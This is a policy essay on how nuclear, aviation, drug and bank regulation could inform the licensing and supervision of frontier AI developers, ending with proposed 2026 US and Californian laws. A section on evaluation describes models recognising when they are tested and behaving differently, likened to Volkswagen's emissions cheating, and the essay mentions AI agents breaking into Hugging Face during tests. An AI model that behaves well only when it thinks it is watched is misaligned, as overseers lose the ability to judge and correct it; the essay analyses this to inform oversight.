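Davis-Besse, where the valve had stuck in 1977, came close to a much worse accident in 2002. In 2001 the NRC had learned that metal tubes in the lids of similar reactors were cracking. The water that leaks from such cracks contains boric acid, which eats through ordinary steel. The NRC asked operators of the plants most at risk to inspect the tubes by the end of that year. Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until it next shut the plant for refuelling, at the end of March 2002.

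NRC staff were worried enough to draft an order to close the plant, but senior officials agreed to let it run until 16 February. The NRC's inspector general found that the officials had delayed the shutdown partly to spare the company the cost, as SEJ's *U.S. Nuclear Regulator Lets Industry Write Rules* recounts. The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, rejected that conclusion.

In March 2002 workers repairing one of the tubes found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football through the thick steel of the lid, leaving only a stainless steel lining about a centimetre thick to hold in the reactor's hot, highly pressurised water.

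The resident inspectors should have had the best chance of catching this. They knew in 2000 about the acid deposits on the lid but didn't realise how serious they were. INPO's regular evaluations did not prevent it either. In 2006 FirstEnergy admitted that employees had knowingly given the NRC false information about earlier inspections of the lid, and agreed to pay $28 million. Like the FAA, the NRC had relied partly on what the company told it about a component that its own staff could not easily see.

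The plant stayed shut for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. The NRC changed its inspections to examine a plant's safety culture more closely, meaning whether people report problems and whether managers put safety before production. It still does not require companies to routinely assess their own safety culture.

### What Japan's regulator did with a warning

In 2000 an engineer who had inspected reactors for General Electric told the Japanese government that TEPCO had been hiding cracks at Fukushima. The engineers who reported problems at Peach Bottom had got that plant closed within a week, but the Japanese regulators gave this engineer's name to TEPCO and left the company to investigate the claim. The public found out two years later. TEPCO's president resigned, and the company had to shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

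Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, and retired officials often took jobs with the electricity companies. Japan had copied the AEC's combination of promotion and regulation in one organisation, which Congress had ended in 1974.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off Fukushima Daiichi's outside power, and a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded its emergency generators. Three reactors melted down. The plant was prepared for waves of about 6 metres. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could exceed 15 metres, but managers put off acting on the estimate and told the regulator about it only four days before the disaster.

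Japan's parliament set up an independent inquiry, which in July 2012 called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO". The inquiry found that the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. The regulator had not made TEPCO act, and companies had successfully resisted stricter rules. This is some of the strongest evidence of regulatory capture in any industry, because investigators could show what officials had known and what they had chosen not to do.

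Japan's operators also had a peer review body, founded in 2005, but it had less influence than INPO. After the accident they replaced it with one modelled more closely on INPO, and the government created a regulator outside the ministry.

The accident also led to the kind of industry-wide shutdown in Japan that American utilities had feared for themselves in 1979. By May 2012 every reactor in the country had stopped, including those of companies that had nothing to do with Fukushima. Germany closed eight reactors within months of the accident. The NRC let American plants keep running but ordered improvements in March 2012.

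### A commission that the president can dismiss

Congress tried to protect the NRC from this kind of pressure. The agency has five commissioners with fixed, staggered terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. By law, the president may remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to send their important new rules to the White House for review. That May he ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. He also told it to reconsider its radiation standards and to cut its panel of outside experts to the minimum the law allows. This is the panel that had doubts about the reactor at Lagoona Beach. The president wants to quadruple the country's nuclear capacity by 2050.

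In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The NRC still quoted the commissioners' legal protection from dismissal in the report it published in May 2026, but that protection probably means little after the Supreme Court's rulings on independent agencies.

*Accelerating NRC Reform* (July 2025), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, recommended "streamlining" the NRC's research office, investigations office and inspector general's office. The inspector general's office had revealed why the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant keep running.

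In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh the NRC's chairman. Nieh had spent many years on the agency's staff and knows the subject well, but he came to the job from Southern Nuclear, which runs several plants that the NRC regulates.

Some new reactors don't go through the NRC. The Energy Department can approve certain test reactors itself, and in 2025 the administration asked it to get at least three running by 4 July 2026. NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had rewritten its safety rules for these reactors and shared them with the companies without making them public. For these projects, the department both promotes and regulates nuclear power, much as the AEC did.

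The case for faster reviews is reasonable. Reviews of new designs have taken years and cost companies many millions of dollars, and delays can keep coal and gas plants running longer. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress passed a law to make the NRC more efficient. A review with a deadline can still be careful if the agency has enough staff, though the dispute over the FDA's deadlines shows how hard it is to be sure of this.

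Dismissing commissioners is more worrying than setting deadlines. An official who votes to close a reactor may cost a company hundreds of millions of dollars and anger a president who wants more nuclear power. If commissioners become reluctant to vote for closures, INPO will probably lose influence too. Philadelphia Electric's board acted on INPO's advice only while the NRC was keeping Peach Bottom shut.

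## Whether these arrangements would work for AI companies

Regulators of aircraft, medicines and reactors had some advantages that a regulator of frontier AI might not have. Six of these advantages seem to have mattered most.

| Condition | Where it helped most | Does it hold for frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Firms need permission at a definite moment | All three industries | Not in American law, though a statute could create one |
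| Everyone agrees on how to measure safety | Medicines | Only for some dangers |
| There are few firms | Aircraft and reactors | Yes, for now |
| One firm's failure hurts the others | Nuclear power | Weakly |
| Independent experts investigate accidents | Aviation | No |
| The state has no stake in speed | Medicines, and nuclear power after 1974 | No |

Congress created several of these conditions, including the requirement for FDA approval and the independence of air accident investigators. If AI lacks one of them, that may be a reason to create it by law rather than to expect a law to fail.

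A measure of safety is harder to create by law. Drug researchers can compare deaths in two groups of patients, and aircraft engineers can load a wing until it breaks. AI evaluators have decent tests of what a model can do, such as the simulated network attack that Britain's AI Security Institute uses. But a model that scores high won't necessarily misuse its ability, and a low score may only mean that the testers did a poor job. There is no accepted way to tell whether a model's chance of escaping its developer's control is one in a thousand or one in a million.

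Between three and six American AI companies work at the frontier, depending on where one draws the line, which is few enough for a regulator to give each its own team. The drawback is that a country hesitates to punish a company it can't replace, a problem prosecutors faced with Boeing. The number of companies may also grow as older capabilities become cheaper to copy.

AI developers mostly do not share the losses from one another's accidents. In 1979 American electricity companies mostly served separate territories, so one company's accident brought its neighbours no new customers. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers. OpenAI had a Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic losing its own, and the June order took Anthropic's models off the market while leaving its rivals' on sale. A catastrophe might lead to restrictions on every developer, but that has not happened yet. Congress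 could create a shared loss by making developers pay for one another's accidents, as it did for reactors. If six developers split the cost of a $10 billion accident equally, each would owe about $1.7 billion. That would give them a good reason to inspect one another, but also a reason to help one another hide an accident.

An AI accident investigator would have a great advantage over the NTSB, because engineers can copy a model's logs and run the same model again in much the same situation, which nobody can do with a crashed aircraft. But an AI accident, unlike an airliner crash, may stay secret inside the company, so the investigator would be of little use unless developers had to report accidents.

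The US government also has strong reasons to want AI developed quickly. It buys AI models, wants to stay ahead of China and welcomes the investment in data centres. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position when it was responsible for both promoting nuclear reactors and regulating their safety.

### What a drug-style licence assumes

*Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024), a preliminary draft by the FDA historian Daniel Carpenter, examines the idea of licensing AI models like medicines, which he later developed into a paper with Carson Ezell. The draft defines approval regulation as a combination of compulsory experiments and a veto. The firm must test its product, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may sell it, so a licence that requires only a form and a fee would not count.

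This combination leads firms to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually has a higher standard than they do. A drug company also has reason to stay honest about one product because it will soon need approval for the next, and new drugs earn more than old ones. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI developers, which replace their best models every few months.

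But Carpenter points out that drug approval relies on three things:

1. The regulator can identify the product.
2. It knows which firms make the product, and where.
3. It has a good idea of what could go wrong and can estimate how likely each harm is. Many drugs damage the liver, for example, so regulators have standard ways to look for that.

Frontier AI fits the second of these fairly well and the others badly. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but a developer can give a model new tools, train it further or run a million copies. Nobody has a complete list of the possible harms, let alone their probabilities, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. The harm can also spread to third parties. A bad drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face harmed a company that had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's tests.

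Carpenter also worried that so many people might build powerful models that no regulator could watch them all. This is a serious problem for models that anyone can download, but those are usually some months behind the most advanced models. Licensing the leading developers would at least give everyone else those months to prepare.

The FDA may have a partial answer to the problem of a changing product. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes how the agency regulates medical devices that use AI, of which it had authorised more than 1,250 by early 2025. A manufacturer can agree in advance with the FDA on which changes it may make without a new review. A frontier developer could have a similar agreement. It might be free to retrain a model on new code, but need permission before connecting the model to the internet or letting it train its successor. The FDA's experience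 is only with narrow systems, though. About three quarters of the devices are for radiology, and none used generative AI.

The draft suggests that governments could still try parts of the licensing system and reverse any that fail. That seems sensible, but they would need to choose the parts carefully, because a licence that applied only to sales would miss some of the most dangerous models.

### A model that never goes on sale

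Suppose that in January a developer finishes training a model that is far better at hacking and AI research than anything on the market. The developer decides never to sell the model, but its own staff immediately start using it to write software and design the next model. In March they give it internet access.

The rules for selling aircraft and medicines would not apply, because the developer has no product to certify. But all three industries also have rules that apply before a sale or when there is no sale.

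| Arrangement | What would trigger it | Who would learn of the model | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Internet access in March, like a prototype's first flight | Company staff acting as delegates, and the regulator if they told it | The regulator, by refusing or restricting a permit |
| Medicines | First use by staff in January, like a first trial on people | The regulator, from the developer's test results | The regulator, before use begins or at any time after |
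| Nuclear regulator | Training, before January, like building a reactor | Inspectors based at the company | The regulator, immediately |
| Nuclear peer review | The next scheduled visit | Engineers from other developers, then their chief executives | Nobody, unless a regulator, insurer or board acted on the findings |

An American manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the FAA before it flies a prototype, even if it never sells one. The certificate bars paying passengers and usually keeps the aircraft away from crowded areas. These rules exist because a falling aircraft can kill people on the ground whether or not anyone has bought it. The same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that can reach other people's computers. However, as with the approval of the 737 MAX, the regulator might not understand what it was permitting, because the people who knew the AI model best would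 work for the developer.

The medicines version would start earlier and put the developer under more pressure to supply evidence. Its effect would depend on how the law distinguished testing a model from using it, because a developer that wanted to avoid the rule could describe months of useful work as a test.

The nuclear arrangements fit this case best. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires a licence to run a reactor, whether or not its electricity is sold, so universities need licences for research reactors too. A comparable AI law would require a licence to train or run any model above some threshold. Inspectors who could read the logs and sit in on meetings would probably know about the new model before most of the company's staff did. Peer review would add expertise, but developers would strongly resist showing rivals their best research, and the reviewers could not stop anything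 on their own. At Peach Bottom, the company did not heed its reviewers until it was ordered to shut the plant down.

Nuclear reactors are easier to regulate in one respect, because it is obvious what a reactor is. Lawmakers would probably have to define a dangerous AI model by the computing power used to build it, and developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less. A data centre is hard to hide, but from outside it looks much the same whether it is serving customers or running a secret model. Even so, a law of this kind would be far better than California's current law, under which the state might learn of the secret model from a confidential quarterly summary and would have no power to stop it.

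### Twenty examiners for each bank

Supervision of large banks may be a better model for inspecting AI companies than inspection of reactors. The dangers at a bank lie mostly in records, software and people's decisions, and they can change in a day. Bank examiners therefore monitor the bank throughout the year instead of relying on an annual inspection. They receive some reports daily, attend internal meetings, question staff and can demand almost any document. Most of the time they check whether the bank manages its risks well, and they examine the data themselves when something looks wrong.

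In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 staff working exclusively on each of the eight largest bank groups, or 120 to 160 people in total. Peter Wills (2025), in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues for similar supervision of AI companies, with power to delay, change or undo a release. Developers would find it harder to prepare because they could not predict the supervisors' questions. Supervisors might also notice a model that a developer's staff were using internally, since supervision would not depend on a launch.

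Supervising six AI developers at the same staffing level would take 90 to 120 people. If each cost $300,000 a year, including overheads, the total would be $27 million to $36 million, about three times the budget of the Commerce Department's testing centre. That is very little money for a government, which could charge the developers fees to cover it, as it does with large banks. Recruitment would be harder, because the staff could earn several times as much at the companies they were supervising.

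Stein and colleagues think an American or European AI auditing body might need hundreds of staff. They based this on a comparison of nine regimes, from aircraft certification and company accounts to cyber security at nuclear plants. For each, they estimated how severe and uncertain the risks were, how much it cost to check a firm's claims, how sensitive the information was and how few firms dominated the market. They then looked at whether public or private bodies designed the audits, collected the evidence and judged it.

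Public bodies did more of the work themselves where these factors were high. For radio devices, where the factors were lower, private auditors collected and judged the evidence, and a public body evaluated the auditors. Stein and colleagues therefore want government staff to take part directly in the most sensitive tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could check a company's management and security under public supervision.

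The comparison did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. It assumed that a regime is effective if it suits the conditions in its industry. So it is decent evidence of what governments do about dangerous and concentrated industries, but not evidence that they are right to do it. Some of the pattern may reflect which disasters frightened legislators.

Bank supervision has had a mixed record. Examiners use a lot of discretion, mostly in secret, and spend their working lives among the people they supervise. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, what had gone wrong with its supervision. Beim reported in 2009 that the New York Fed's staff deferred too much to the banks and were afraid to speak up.

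Bank regulators have several defences against this kind of capture. They can move examiners to a different bank every few years and make them wait before taking a job at a bank they supervised. They can also compare how several banks handle the same problem, or give two agencies overlapping responsibilities. All of these could help with AI, but rotation would help less because there are only a handful of companies and their staff often know one another.

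Examiners may also see a problem and fail to act. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. It was not one of the eight largest banks, so it was supervised less intensively for most of its history. But the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had not acted forcefully enough on what they knew.

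### When the model recognises the test

Even well-staffed supervisors with complete access might not be able to judge an AI model. Rost argues that oversight normally relies on overseers being able to evaluate what they oversee, and that they become less able to do this as AI systems become more capable than the people checking them. Frontier models can often detect when someone is testing them, with up to 80 per cent accuracy, and can behave differently as a result. Access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this, because nobody can yet use them to predict how the model will behave in every situation.

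Nuclear weapons inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium without being as clever as the people who built the plant. AI models are harder to inspect, because tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one.

Car regulators have faced a simpler version of the problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official laboratory test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Regulators missed this when they tested the cars in their laboratories. Researchers found the discrepancy in 2014 by fitting cars with instruments and driving them on the road. Volkswagen's engineers knew what the software did because they had written it, but an AI developer might not know that its model was behaving differently in tests.

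Evaluators could be much more likely to miss dangerous behaviour if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one out of every 1,000 tasks, and evaluators give it 3,000 test tasks. If it can't tell that these are tests, there is only about a 5 per cent chance that it will behave well in all of them. But if it recognises four fifths of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 600 can reveal the dangerous behaviour, and the chance that the evaluators see none rises to about 55 per cent. They could make up for this by running five times as many tests, but no number would be enough if the model recognised every test.

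Rost also rated six existing arrangements on six criteria, including accountability, to see whether oversight gets worse as this gap in ability grows. The FDA's regulation of medical devices did well, and voluntary commitments by AI developers did worst, failing on four of the six. This is weak evidence for the argument, as Rost largely admits. One person did all the ratings, and the arrangements for the most capable AI also had the weakest legal powers, which alone might explain why they failed. The argument about tests is stronger than the ratings and doesn't depend on them.

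There are three partial answers. First, evaluators can examine a model's behaviour in ordinary use, as the Volkswagen researchers did with cars, for example by reading logs of its real work inside the company. This detects harm only after it has begun, and a model that assumes it is always being observed could still hide how it would behave unobserved.

Supervisors can also check the limits around a model instead of the model itself. They can see whether it has internet access, who must approve its actions and whether anyone reads the alerts. They don't need to be cleverer than the model to make these checks, which might have stopped the Hugging Face break-in sooner. But the checks may help less in future if models become good enough at hacking to get past almost any barrier.

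Finally, the effect of this uncertainty depends on who has the burden of proof. If a government has to prove that a model is dangerous, a model that hides its behaviour will stay in use, whereas if the developer has to prove that it is safe, the same uncertainty is a reason to refuse permission. The objection is therefore much stronger against voluntary testing than against licensing. It still applies to licensing, because a regulator that could never be satisfied would have to ban every advanced model or accept evidence it did not trust.

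### How much of a lead a licence would cost

The usual political objection to strict licensing is that it would hand China the lead in AI. A less careful government might then control the most powerful systems, and American caution would have made nobody safer. American officials reasoned similarly about reactors in the 1950s.

Whether this is right depends on how long the reviews take and what they delay. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and each new model needs a two-month review before sale. Customers get each model two months later, but the developers keep working on the next one during the review. The American lead in products on sale falls to four months and stays there.

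Reviewing models before internal use could delay developers more than reviewing them before sale. If developers rely on each new model to build the next, a two-month wait delays every later model. In the worst case, where research stops during each review, three reviews would use up the six-month lead. So the argument about China is strongest against a licence for internal use, where a licence may be needed most, and weakest against a licence to sell. A regulator could reduce the delay by letting research continue under restrictions, such as no internet access, while it examined the model.

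A single review lasting ten months, as the FDA's usually do, would use up the whole lead, so the objection rules out copying the FDA's timetable unless China agreed to something similar. The objection is much weaker against incident reports or resident inspectors, because neither has to delay anything.

Supporters of licensing can also point out that it could protect America's lead, because a regulator could make good security a condition of the licence. Chinese laboratories have used fake accounts to copy American models, and anyone who stole a model's weights would catch up immediately.

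China also has a licensing system. Since August 2023, companies there have had to register generative AI services with the authorities before offering them to the public, and they had registered 346 by March 2025. China's AI industry has still grown quickly, which shows that registration need not stop an industry. But the authorities mainly care about political content, and the rules exempt models that companies don't offer to the public, so China's system doesn't suggest that Beijing would match American rules on internal use.

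### Three bills in Congress and a plan in California

American politicians have started to propose much stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws, and California may go further on its own.

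| Proposal | Information it would add | Leverage it would add | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, tests before internal use or release, incident reports | Emergency stop orders, power to block a release, limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft in the House |
| MONITOR Act | Checks by independent organisations | A licence before release | Introduced in the Senate |
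| FRONTIER Act, revised | Checks by independent organisations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised House bill |
| California recommendations | Independent tests during training, development and use, and more incident reports | Emergency shutdown, and a cap on AI that designs its own successors | Not yet a bill |

Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. This proposal best fits the example of the unsold model, because government evaluators would test the model before staff could use it. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban research that AI does entirely on its own. Developers would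 be liable for unintended harm that their models did to outsiders. That would make each company more careful about its own models, but it wouldn't give companies the shared loss that made nuclear operators watch one another.

Most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. If it became law in March 2027, evaluators might not arrive until September 2028, by which time developers would have replaced their models several times. The emergency powers would start almost immediately and would resemble the power the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June, but a statute would authorize them. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also promises "due process", which Anthropic complained it had not received.

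Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would do more to shift the burden of proof for models on sale, but its licence applies to release, so it would not by itself stop a developer from using an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The original bill, which Republican Jay Obernolte sponsored in July, would have set uniform national rules to avoid "a patchwork of state regulations", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Democrat Lori Trahan has since revised it to preserve stricter state laws, and Obernolte has not signed on to her version.

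All three put the regulator in a department whose job includes promoting American business, under a secretary the president can dismiss. All three would add a lot of information and leverage but not much independence. Congress dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear power by creating a separate commission, although recent Supreme Court rulings have made it easier for a president to control such commissions.

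None of the bills is close to becoming law. House committees had approved 11 AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed by early January will expire with the current Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the next Congress, but they will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

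The developers are lobbying for their own versions. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona has also called for AI regulation, and in a September speech he criticised Trump and the House Speaker for not taking the dangers seriously. His main bill, described in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026), would create a federal trust fund for workers and communities and require the companies that benefit most from AI to contribute. The fund could help people who lose their jobs, but it would not help a regulator find out what a model can do or stop a developer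 from using it.

California could act sooner. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations under which the state rather than the companies would set minimum safety standards, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations include independent testing at every stage of training and development, which would cover even a model that never went on sale. Newsom leaves office in January, but the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, as Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports.

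A Californian law would have an advantage over the EU's because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in the state, where inspectors could visit them. But it would also face more opposition. The companies could threaten to move, and the Justice Department's group for challenging state AI laws would probably go to court. The state would also have to hire people who could tell when a shutdown was justified.

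The White House prefers to rely on auditors. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This could get more outsiders into the companies well before any of the bills could. But a company that hires its own auditor can usually replace it, so an auditor with alarming findings would still need someone else to act on them.
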